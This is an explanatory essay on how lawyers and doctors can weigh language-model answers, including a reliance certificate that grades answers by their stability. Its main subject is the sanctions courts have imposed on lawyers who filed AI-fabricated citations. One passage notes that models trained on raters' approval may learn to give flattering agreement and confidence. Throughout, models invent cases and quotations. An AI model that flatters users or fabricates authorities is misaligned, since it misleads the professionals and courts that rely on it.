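Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two experts who disagree. All five have some counterpart for models.

| Evidence | For a colleague | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | They explain their reasoning and answer objections | It supplies reasons and rebuttals on request, for either side |
| Agreement from others | Colleagues who reached the same view separately | Other models, often trained on much of the same text |
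| Appraisal by other experts | Degrees, licences and references | Test scores and published evaluations, but rarely a licence |
| Interests and biases | Fees, ambitions and loyalties | The company's interests, and training that rewards answers people like |
| Track record | Past work that the signer has seen | Potentially thousands of checked answers, for one version and one kind of task |

Goldman allows that a novice may infer expertise from how someone handles objections, but he warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of it, since a practised debater can give them too. Such replies from a model are close to worthless as a sign, because it can defend a false claim as fluently as a true one. A lawyer or doctor, unlike a novice, can judge the argument itself, but doing so means verifying the answer rather than deferring to the model.

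Experts can easily underrate bias in a language model because it has no career or financial interests. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Reynolds describes a different source of bias in models. A model trained on people's ratings may learn to produce what the raters approve of, including agreement and confidence. A lawyer who asks a model for a case supporting the client's position has already shown which answer they want.

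Agreement between sources adds evidence only when they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable some evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. For two sources, X and Y, who both endorse a claim H:

P(X and Y endorse H | H true) / P(X and Y endorse H | H false) = [P(X endorses | H true) / P(X endorses | H false)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, H true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, H false)]

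Suppose model X endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If a claim started at even odds, X's endorsement raises the odds to 4 to 1, making the claim 80% likely. If model Y then agrees with X 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true, Y's agreement adds nothing. But if Y agrees 90% of the time when X is right and only 30% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement raises the odds to 12 to 1, making the claim about 92% likely. So asking a second model to confirm the first is useful only to the extent that the second would catch the first one's mistakes.

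A lawyer who would approve and sign a model's draft as often when it was wrong as when it was right is what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector. The judge can sanction that lawyer over the brief but has no more reason to believe it because the lawyer signed it.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice in 2001 could not judge a prediction of an eclipse in 2130, but anyone in the right place that day could see whether it was correct. Anyone can check many legal claims within minutes by opening the case. A firm could check a sample of a tool's citations each month and keep the results. Medical claims often take longer to check, and a patient may recover or decline for reasons unrelated to the advice. In both professions, the record goes out of date when the vendor replaces the model.

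### A certificate based on behaviour

Some questions never get a clear answer that could go into a track record. For these, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a "reliance certificate", which grades a single recommendation by how well it holds up when the question changes.

Suppose a lawyer asks a model whether a tenant whose landlord has changed the locks should seek an urgent court order or sue for damages. The procedure first repeats the question ten times to see whether the answer stays the same. It then rewords the question without changing its meaning, for instance by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse. Next, it narrows the question, perhaps to tenants with young children or those who have already found another home. Last, it broadens the question or moves it to a related setting, such as commercial leases.

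A recommendation that changes during the repeats or rewordings receives "No Warrant". One that changes only when the question narrows receives "Conditional Warrant", which means the lawyer should find out which kind of tenant this is. One that changes only in the broader or related settings receives "Basic Warrant", and one that never changes receives "Strong Warrant".

Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 questions with two options each. The number graded No Warrant ranged from 25 for the strongest OpenAI model they tested to 81 for a small Llama model. The certificate also detected some misplaced confidence. Two models reported 100% confidence about whether a musician should sell out a 100-seat venue or sell 750 tickets in a 1,000-seat one, but their answers changed when the question was repeated and reworded. On another 40 questions that experts had graded or reviewed in advance, the certificate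 matched the expected grade exactly 30% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 25% by chance.

For a professional, the certificate's main weakness is that it measures stability, and a model can be stably wrong. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model might earn Strong Warrant for everything. They also say that a finite set of variations can miss the one that matters, that they tested only choices between two options, and that the grade cannot determine whether to act, because that depends on the stakes. They checked the grades against how much members of the public agreed with one another. For six of the seven models, higher grades went with more agreement, but agreement is also an imperfect guide to truth. For example, the participants were fairly divided over whether coal or solar power does more environmental harm for the same amount of energy.

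The certificate might help a lawyer see which facts about a client could change the advice. It is the wrong tool for checking a citation, because a model could give the same false account of a well-known case under every variation. Reading the case would expose the error.

### One legal proposition from three sources

Suppose the tenant's lawyer wants to tell the court that a landlord who changes the locks without a court order must pay the tenant's hotel bills. A junior colleague, a citation database and a model each supply the same case as authority.

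If the case comes from a junior whose work has been good, the lawyer can reasonably assume that the junior found it, read it and would have mentioned any serious doubts. The lawyer can ask how closely the facts match, and the junior can admit to having skimmed the second half. Hardwig's chain is intact here, and the junior also gives the kind of assurance Moran describes. This justifies believing the junior, but it does not replace the signer's own judgement. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a lawyer who signs a filing cannot leave that judgement to a trusted subordinate or partner. The lawyer should still read the passage that the brief relies on, though the junior's work tells them where to look and what to worry about.

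When the database displays an opinion, the lawyer can normally assume that the case exists and that the text is accurate. The lawyer is reading the judge's own words, much as Freiman's phone passes on the brother's message. But the database gives no assurance that the case supports this argument for this tenant. An editor's summary at the top may help, but the editor wrote it without the tenant's facts in mind, so the lawyer still needs to read the case.

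When a model answers from its training alone, the lawyer cannot assume that the case it cites exists or that anyone has read it for this purpose. The lawyer has to treat the answer as a lead, find the case elsewhere and read it. If the model used retrieval and links to the opinion, the lawyer can check that the case exists by opening the link in a trusted database, but this doesn't show whether the model described the case correctly. A good record on similar questions can justify starting with the model's suggestion or spending less time on minor points, but it cannot replace the reading that the lawyer's signature certifies.

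Courts have applied similar reasoning to expert witnesses. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes *Kohls*, in which the court did not fault a professor for using AI in his research but objected to substituting its answers for independent judgement. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, another court refused to exclude an expert who had used a model to double-check his work. He had formed his own view before consulting it, so the model's answer could confirm or contradict that view.

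A junior, a database and a model differ most when the lawyer also states in the brief that no higher court has disagreed. The lawyer cannot establish that by reading one case and has to rely on someone else's search. A junior can list the searches they ran, and a database has known coverage and flags many later decisions that criticise or overrule a case. A model may have run a proper search, a poor one or none at all, and its answer would read the same whichever it did. Unless the lawyer can inspect a log of the model's searches, they have to run the search again.

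## How have courts punished lawyers who filed unchecked model output?

A lawyer who files model output without reading the cited cases usually hears about it from the judge or from an opponent who has tried to look a case up. Courts already had the powers to respond, because lawyers misstated authorities long before they had language models. Judges have had to work out how harshly to use those powers on people who were often careless rather than dishonest. So far, their responses range from a written warning to the loss of the client's whole case.

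### Court powers and the state of mind they require

Most American federal judges start with Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under its objective "reasonable inquiry" test, the judge compares what the lawyer did with what a competent lawyer would have done. The judge may impose only the punishment needed to deter that lawyer, or others in the same position, from similar conduct.

An opponent seeking a Rule 11 sanction must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing. This grace period does not apply when a judge acts without a request, so some appeals courts require more than carelessness in those cases. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, requires conduct "akin to contempt". Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama held in her *Sanctions Order* (2025) in *Johnson v. Dunn* that this phrase does not require proof of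 what the lawyer believed.

Rule 11 also does not cover motions about discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial), and both of the tainted motions in *Johnson* concerned discovery. Where the rule does not apply, judges can use their inherent power to control the people who appear before them, but they normally need to find bad faith before using it to impose serious penalties.

| Power | State of mind required | What the judge can order |
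|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, at the opponent's request | Carelessness is enough | A fine, the opponent's legal fees, non-monetary orders |
| Rule 11, on the judge's own initiative | In some circuits, bad faith or conduct "akin to contempt" | A fine paid to the court, non-monetary orders |
| Inherent power (US) | Normally bad faith, or conduct so extreme that it implies bad faith | Fees, removal from the case, dismissal |
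| Referral to the bar (US) | None for the referral, though a charge of lying to a court requires knowledge | An investigation by the licensing body |
| Wasted costs order (England) | Negligence is enough | Payment of the costs that the lawyer's conduct wasted |
| Referral to the regulator (England) | None for the referral | An investigation by the regulator |
| Contempt of court (England) | More than carelessness, broadly the absence of an honest belief that the material was true | A fine or prison |

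A lawyer who believes a model's citation and files it without checking has failed to make a reasonable inquiry, but has not lied. Judges who want to impose more than a modest fine therefore have to explain why trusting the model was worse than negligent.

### From a $5,000 fine to dismissal

*Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case with the invented *Varghese* decision, began as a passenger's injury claim against an airline. His lawyers' research subscription did not cover the federal cases they needed, so they used ChatGPT. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. When the airline's lawyers challenged the citations, the passenger's two lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

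Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found bad faith in "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". So the penalty rested largely on what the lawyers did after the challenge, and it gave later judges little guidance on how to punish a lawyer who admits the error immediately.

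In the English case *Ayinde v Haringey*, a homeless man's claim for housing, a barrister still in training cited five cases that did not exist. The law centre acting with her dismissed the errors as cosmetic when the council's lawyers asked about them. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each in wasted costs. In June 2025 two senior High Court judges considered the matter alongside a claim against a bank. In that claim, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of 45 citations were to cases that did not exist.

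The judges referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators. They held that the barrister had met the threshold for contempt proceedings, because she had either deliberately invented her citations or used AI and then denied it. They chose not to start proceedings, partly because she was so junior and had perhaps lacked proper supervision. The solicitor had filed more fake citations than the barrister and arguably shown less judgement of his own, but he did not meet the threshold because he had not known that the citations were fake.

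In *Johnson v. Dunn* the following month, Manasco decided that fines were the wrong punishment. Lawyers at the firm Butler Snow were defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit, and two of their motions contained five false citations from ChatGPT. Manasco publicly reprimanded three of the lawyers, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar and their other licensing authorities. She also made them disclose the order to current clients, opposing lawyers and the judges in their pending cases, according to Legal AI Governance, a website that tracks these decisions.

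Manasco reasoned that a sanction should make misuse unprofitable, and that a modest fine does little if the client learns of the misconduct and keeps the lawyer anyway. That concern applied here, because a representative of the state attorney general's office had told her that the leader of the lawyers' practice group was still its counsel of choice. She did not suspend anyone from practice in her district. An outside firm had checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 of the lawyers' firm's filings and found no other invented citations.

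The largest American penalty came in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* describes three briefs, filed over five months, that contained 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations. The judge fined the lead lawyer $15,500 under an Oregon appeals court's formula of $500 for each fake citation and $1,000 for each fake quotation. Local counsel had to pay part of the opponents' legal fees, which brought the total to $110,204.38.

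The judge also struck out the briefs and dismissed the claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring them again. Dismissal normally punishes a client for the lawyer's conduct, but here there was evidence that one of the clients had helped to generate the citations. The lawyers had made things worse by deleting the fake cases while keeping the statements of law that the cases supposedly supported, which the judge called a cover-up.

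UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes several more heavy penalties from March 2026. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found fake citations and misstatements of the case's own record. It ordered the two lawyers to pay more than $30,000 in legal fees, double the opponents' costs, and $15,000 each as punishment. The judges stressed that they had been forced to verify every citation themselves.

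In *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, an Alabama federal judge ordered the plaintiff's lawyer, Franklin Eaton, to pay $55,597 in fees after finding that he had acted in bad faith. For a year, the court's opinion must be filed in every case in which he appears. The judge also recommended that the state bar find him incompetent to practise. On the same day, in *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, another Alabama judge suspended a lawyer from practising in the Northern District for three months and ordered the lawyer to pay more than $47,000 in fees.

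Invented facts can be harder to find than invented cases. A 2026 murder appeal in New Mexico involved four invented witnesses. No legal database would have exposed them, so finding them required someone who knew the trial record.

### What the ordinary case costs

These orders are not typical. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded Charlotin's database in October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving lawyers. Only 158 of them, about 27%, recorded a meaningful sum of money, with a median of $3,000 that includes both fines and fee awards. The database records no payment by the lawyers, or groups of lawyers, in the other 429 entries.

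An earlier version of Charlotin's list gives a sense of the ordinary cases. It includes 18 American decisions about lawyers from 9 to 23 January 2026. Five ended in a warning, two in a referral to the bar and one in a $7,000 payment. In others, the judge told the lawyer to inform the client or have staff read the transcript of the hearing. Some of these cases were unfinished, so a lawyer whom the judge had ordered to explain a citation may have been punished later. In *Gharavi v. Google*, the judge refused to impose sanctions because a false citation had come from Bloomberg Law, a professional research service, and the lawyer had not acted recklessly or in bad faith.

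The severity of the penalty depends largely on what the lawyer does once someone questions a citation. In another Oregon case, *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, a firm that had filed two fake citations satisfied the court by promptly admitting it and taking its own corrective steps. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practice before it for six months. It also suggested that early disclosure might have reduced the penalty. Belanger (2025), in *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, reviewed 23 sanctions cases and found that many judges made the same point.

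This rewards honesty, which is sensible because a court needs to find the other errors quickly. But it also means that the size of the penalty often depends on the lawyer's candour, while the failure to check, which all these lawyers share, adds only a small and fairly uniform amount.

A sanction can also lead to professional discipline, though this may take a long time. In 2025 a federal judge ordered a Cleveland lawyer to pay $7,500 for citing four cases that did not exist. She had responded to a request for the cases by filing 1,395 pages of other case law, and she admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the Ohio Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely in November 2026. The suspension covered five client matters, including one that led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment,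 so the fake cases were only part of the reason. By her disciplinary hearing she had paid none of the $7,500, despite agreeing to instalments of $250 a month.

English courts still see such cases, including from the state's own lawyers. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited an invented case to the High Court. The reference reportedly came from an AI answer in an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

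### How Charlotin counts cases

Nearly every statistic about these cases comes from Charlotin's database. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November. Charlotin started the database in April 2025 because he wanted to know whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts. He finds cases through tips from readers, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags decisions.

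Charlotin counts a case if a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he does include some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The 2,334 cases include warnings and orders to explain, so not all of them are sanctions.

The count is a minimum for the number of filings with fake citations. A fake citation enters the database only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin or a reader finds the decision. Lawyers may quietly withdraw a bad brief or settle the case before anyone checks. Many courts outside the United States publish too little for a researcher to search well. Even so, Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, and does not regard hallucinations as a major problem.

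Most entries do not concern lawyers. Of the American cases in October, 885 involved people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose and often no access to a commercial database. The gap is wider in Britain. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026), a barrister, classified 64 of 100 British entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18 as involving lawyers or their firms. The other 18 were mixed or unclear. The group of 64 includes lawyers acting for themselves and companies with no lawyer. Lee includes suspected and disputed incidents, and warns that an entry does not establish misconduct.

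### Which lawyers get caught

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis, Pfefferkorn took 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, covering June 2023 to early October 2025, and identified the firm behind each filing from court records and firms' websites. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers.

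Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%; the rest fit neither category. Only 34 of the cases identified a tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including a family court lawyer who appeared in four within 30 days.

We cannot conclude from these figures that small firms are more careless, because small practices make up much of the American profession and Pfefferkorn did not compare their share of the cases with their share of lawyers or of court filings. A large firm may also have staff who check citations before filing, or enough money to settle the matter if they miss one. A lawyer working alone has neither and may not have a full research subscription. A general chatbot is cheap help for that lawyer, and nobody else reads the brief before it reaches the judge.

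Butler Snow was one of the larger firms in the sample. Its lawyers filed five false citations even though they had colleagues, subscriptions and a written AI policy.

### Why lawyers did not check

The partner in *Johnson* first used ChatGPT to ask about his diet, family trips and colleges for his son. He then used it for background research for work, and later asked it for cases to support two arguments. He knew that the firm restricted such use and accepted that he had broken its policy.

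A more junior lawyer drafted, signed and filed both motions. He checked the partner's additions for grammar and typing errors but not for accuracy, because he did not usually check citations that a supervisor had added. The leader of the practice group did not review one of the motions. He scanned the other on a Sunday night, looking mainly at the facts and headings, and replied within about fifteen minutes. He thought a detailed review was unnecessary because the partner had already done one.

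Two of these three lawyers trusted a colleague, as lawyers in that office had done for years. The arrangement worked as long as whoever added a case had read it. Once the partner took his cases from a model, his colleagues were relying on an inquiry nobody had made, and nothing in the draft showed this.

Other lawyers misunderstood the tool. *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* (Brinsa) describes a case involving the insurer State Farm in which an outside lawyer said she had believed that her AI platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. Some lawyers blamed other people. A Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern was suspended in 2023 for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) also lists apologies, blaming the software and plain denial among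 lawyers' responses.

Lawyers facing sanctions have every reason to claim a misunderstanding, but these accounts are plausible. Deliberately filing a fake citation makes little sense, because the opponent can expose it in a minute and it gains the client almost nothing. Most of these lawyers probably thought the risk was close to zero, and raising the fine from $5,000 to $50,000 does little more to deter people who don't think it applies to them.

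### Whether sanctions deter

Judges have mostly concluded that the early penalties failed. Manasco argued that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would be fewer cases for her to cite. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson recount in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that an Indiana federal judge reached a similar view in February 2025. The yearly totals seem to support them. Vaquill counted 14 American entries involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

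A rising total does not prove that sanctions had no effect, because far more lawyers now use these tools. In Texas, the share of attorneys using AI doubled between 2024 and 2026. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The number of cases involving lawyers rose much faster than either measure, but people were also looking harder for errors. Opponents now have a reason to check every citation, since they can recover their fees if they find a fake, and Charlotin has built software that detects fakes. Nobody can calculate whether the average user became more careful without knowing how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers filed and what share of the errors were caught.

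People who represent themselves are a rough comparison group for lawyers. They use similar tools and can also lose money or their case, but they face no professional discipline and probably read less about sanctions. If the threat to lawyers' licences and reputations were having a strong effect, their share of the cases should be shrinking. Langham's totals and Vaquill's figures for the first two years show no such decline.

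| American entries | All | Lawyers | Lawyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 | 38% |
| 2025 | 524 | 208 | 40% |
| 2026, to 27 July | 668 | 256 | 38% |

This is weak evidence against deterrence. Lawyers may have adopted AI faster than other litigants, in which case a steady share would hide some improvement. The first two years also contain very few cases. Still, if three years of well-publicised punishments had greatly changed lawyers' habits, their share would probably have fallen at least slightly.

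The punishments may also have been less frightening than the headlines suggest. In Langham's figures, which include people representing themselves, 97 of the 524 American cases from 2025 (19%) led to a monetary sanction, compared with 58 of 668 (9%) from the first seven months of 2026. Referrals to disciplinary authorities fell from 11% to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases were still open, so the true fall is smaller, but there is no sign that the typical offender faced a harsher response as the largest awards grew. Research on crime has generally found that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, and a lawyer who reads about *Couvrette* has little reason to expect a similar order.

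Penalties can also be hard to collect. The Cleveland lawyer paid nothing towards hers for months. In New York, a federal judge ended a case over AI-generated citations and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed them. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that he had given those lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly.

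The number of recorded cases has fallen during 2026, but much of the fall since the spring could be due to decisions reaching the database late. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. The most recent figures will rise as more decisions arrive. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 at the end of December 2025, but later totals imply about 940 decisions from before 2026, so roughly a quarter of them must have arrived after the year ended.

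Charlotin credits the decline largely to better models and tools. Liu and colleagues tested older products, giving about 100 legal drafting requests to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checking more than 8,000 citations. The error rate fell sharply after GPT-3.5 but then rose again, to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Both findings can be right, because GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025 and current models are much stronger. If Charlotin's explanation is correct, fewer fake cases will reach the courts even if lawyers check no more than before.

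Courts could also make it nearly certain that fake citations are caught. Liu and colleagues tested whether a model could find errors planted in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. With access to legal databases and the web, GPT-5 caught every citation to a non-existent case, 97% of citations that gave a real case the wrong name, and 84% of passages that misrepresented what a real case had decided. If a clerk ran every brief through such a system on arrival, the court would expose most fake citations within the day, which should do more to change lawyers' habits than another large fee award. Lawyers could run the same check before filing.

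Such a system would deal mainly with the errors that are easiest to punish. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes a growing number of polished briefs in which every case is real but no lawyer seems to have engaged with the record or the research. Rule 11 still applies to those briefs if the argument has no serious basis in law. If the argument is merely weak, the judge rejects it and the client loses, but nobody has grounds to ask whether the lawyer thought about it before signing.

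## Who answers besides the person who used the model?

A court filing often names several lawyers who had no part in using a model to write it, such as a senior lawyer who signed it or a local lawyer who filed it. Opposing lawyers and a judge then read it. Any of these people could catch a fake citation, and American courts now penalise some of them for missing one.

### A fake case with five signatures

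In a patent suit brought by Lexos Media, the retailer Overstock wanted to exclude Lexos's technical expert because he had used an incomplete definition of a patent term. In July 2025, Lexos's lawyers cited a Kansas decision, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, to show that courts prefer milder remedies. According to *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 2026), the case does not exist, and its docket number belongs to a Social Security appeal handled by Julie Robinson, the judge in the patent suit.

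The drafter, Sandeep Seth, had practised law for over thirty years. He asked ChatGPT for helpful case law and circulated a draft without checking the results. For a second draft, he asked ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order denying Overstock's motion, which produced more false authorities. An associate at another firm on the case then added exhibit numbers and suggested small typographical fixes. The lead attorney and a senior colleague let their names appear on the brief without opening it. Local counsel in Kansas received it on the day it was due, read it, noticed nothing odd and filed it.

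Overstock's lawyers found the false citations and listed them in a table attached to their reply. Eight days later, Seth asked to correct the brief, but the docket text gave Robinson no sign of possible misconduct, so she learned of it only when she reviewed the motions months afterwards. She then ordered all five signatories to show cause, that is, to explain why the court should not punish them. In February 2026 she found that all five had broken Rule 11, because a signer cannot delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry. She publicly admonished all of them and fined four.

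Seth received the largest fine, $5,000. Robinson also cancelled his permission to appear in the case and told him to report himself to his licensing authorities. She accepted that his mother and aunt had been dying at the time and that he was sorry. But he could have asked a colleague for help or the court for more time. He admitted he did not understand the tool, and she treated his use of it anyway as an aggravating factor. He had also claimed that about 95% of the brief was human work. Robinson found that every citation in it, apart from generic references to the standard for expert evidence, came from ChatGPT and was faulty.

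The lead attorney and his senior colleague each had to pay $3,000 for signing a brief they had not read. They argued that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect Seth, who worked elsewhere. Robinson replied that they did not have to sign, and noted that neither man accepted responsibility or showed remorse. Because the lead attorney also managed the firm, she ordered him to introduce procedures for checking legal authority. A ban without training, enforcement or verification would not protect a firm that files briefs jointly with outsiders.

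Local counsel was fined $1,000. He had at least read the brief, acknowledged that he should have checked it, and volunteered not to sponsor out-of-state lawyers for a year. His firm had also adopted a verification policy. The associate had broken the rule too but was not fined. Robinson thought the associate's superiors had put him in an "untenable position" by having him make minor edits to a senior lawyer's work without reviewing its substance.

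Robinson was harder on the senior signers than some earlier judges had been. She cited a Wyoming case and an Oklahoma case in which the drafter paid $3,000 and a signer who had not checked the work paid $1,000. Her ruling also depended partly on where her court was, because carelessness was enough there. Some circuits require more than carelessness when a judge acts without a request, and a co-signer who knew nothing about the model would be harder to fine in those circuits.

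Five lawyers would waste time if each looked up the same eleven authorities. Robinson criticised the team's "collective failure to devise a system of checking", which suggests that a signer might reasonably rely on someone else's thorough check, though she did not rule on that. Putting fewer names on the brief would be a simpler way to avoid the duplicated work.

Assigning someone to check the work does not always catch errors either. *Anatomy Of A Citation Hallucination* (Riley, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Amazon in which lawyers used an AI tool to "harmonize" drafts of a brief. They told the judge that the tool had introduced a fake citation and that a fifth-year associate assigned to check the citations had missed it.

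Seth promised never to use AI to find case law again. Robinson called this insufficient because his violation was failing to understand the tool and check its output. Seth came closer to her view in a statement quoted in Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026), saying that firms should not use AI for case law research without strict policies on independent verification.

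### Supervisors and firms

A New York judge looked more closely at what a supervisor needs to know. The lawsuit, *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C* (Kevins, 2026), blames an architect for the collapse of a house during construction. An associate who had joined the bar about a year earlier filed the architect's opposition to a motion. She had copied much of it from a brief in an unrelated case, including citations to cases that did not exist. The judge in that case had already condemned the fake citations.

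The associate said she had found the brief on Westlaw and had not used AI. Judge Linda Kevins doubted this, but held that the filing was sanctionable either way. The associate's supervisor said that he had seen no sign of a problem at his level of review, and that any use of AI would have broken the firm's handbook. He also testified that he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff", although he thought the firm had recently acquired the AI version of Westlaw. Kevins concluded that he could not properly supervise an associate's use of a tool he did not know how to use.

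He had made things worse after the opposing lawyers complained, when he and another senior lawyer revised the associate's letter to the court. The letter apologised for "citation inaccuracies" without admitting that the cases were fake. Kevins fined the associate and the supervisor $1,000 each and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 towards the opponents' legal fees, but she did not refer anyone for discipline.

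Unlike the Kansas associate, the New York associate paid a fine, probably because she had put the fake cases into the brief herself. The firm's larger payment makes sense, since a firm chooses its research tools and decides how much time people have to review one another's work. But Delaware's Court of Chancery ordered a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger to pay $2,500 for failing to verify a brief with AI-generated errors and decided not to penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

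The New York firm's handbook restricted the use of AI but did not cover copying from a brief that someone else might have written with AI, which the supervisor conceded was possibly a hole in the policy. A supervisor who asks only whether an associate used a model will miss this kind of error, but would catch it by asking whether the associate has read every case.

### Local counsel in Mississippi and Delaware

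A lawyer from another state usually needs a court's permission to appear in a single case (admission *pro hac vice*) and a local lawyer to sponsor them. The local lawyer may do little of the writing, but courts rely on them to make sure the visiting lawyer follows the rules. Kearney (2026) explains in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* that local lawyers swear to do this in Philadelphia's federal court.

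Both sides failed at this in *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. The dispute was over legal fees that a Louisiana lawyer said the city owed him. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find six of the cases the parties cited. Three of the six appeared in a motion challenging a bill that the city's lawyers, not the city, had to pay.

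In June 2026 Aycock fined the plaintiff's out-of-state lawyer $2,500 and the city's out-of-state lawyer $3,500, and barred both from her court for two years. She found that both had acted in bad faith. The city's lawyer had ignored her own firm's verification policy and used research software that she knew was not designed to cover Mississippi law. The plaintiff's lawyer said she had not known what a hallucinated case was, but Aycock did not believe her. Two months after apologising at the January hearing, that lawyer filed more fake authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case.

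Neither local lawyer had used AI or known that their co-counsel had. Aycock called them careless but did not find bad faith. She fined them $1,000 each, removed them from the case and referred all four lawyers for discipline. She had already cancelled the March trial, and both clients now had 60 days to find new lawyers.

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules with a brief that contained false AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them.

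| Local counsel | Part in the filing | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | Read the brief on the day it was due but did not check citations | Accepted responsibility and stopped sponsoring visiting lawyers for a year | Admonishment and $1,000 fine |
| Mississippi, for the plaintiff | Discussed drafts with co-counsel but did not check citations | Accepted responsibility, audited the plaintiff's filings and reported herself to the state bar | $1,000 fine, removal from the case and referral for discipline |
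| Mississippi, for the city | Never saw the filings, having let co-counsel add his signature to earlier ones unread | Accepted responsibility and reported himself to the state bar | $1,000 fine, removal from the case and referral for discipline |
| Delaware | Said he received the brief at the last minute | Accepted responsibility | Finding that he broke conduct rules, but no fine |

The Mississippi and Delaware judges agreed that local counsel had breached their duties but differed over the penalty. Lawyers in both cases accepted responsibility, so that does not explain the difference. The clearest factual difference is that the Delaware lawyer said he had little time to review one brief, whereas the Mississippi lawyers had routinely let co-counsel file work they had not checked. Aycock's court had also sanctioned lawyers in two similar cases the previous December. But the Kansas lawyer also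 received his brief at the last minute and still had to pay, so judges' discretion probably explains some of the difference.

Local counsel can also face much larger bills. In *Couvrette*, the Oregon winery case, the court ordered local counsel to pay 15% of the opponents' legal fees for that stage of the case, or more than $14,000, according to UIC Law Library. The out-of-state lawyers had to pay the rest, over $80,000. A local lawyer who earns a modest fee for filing other people's briefs could easily lose more than that fee.

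### The duty to check an opponent's citations

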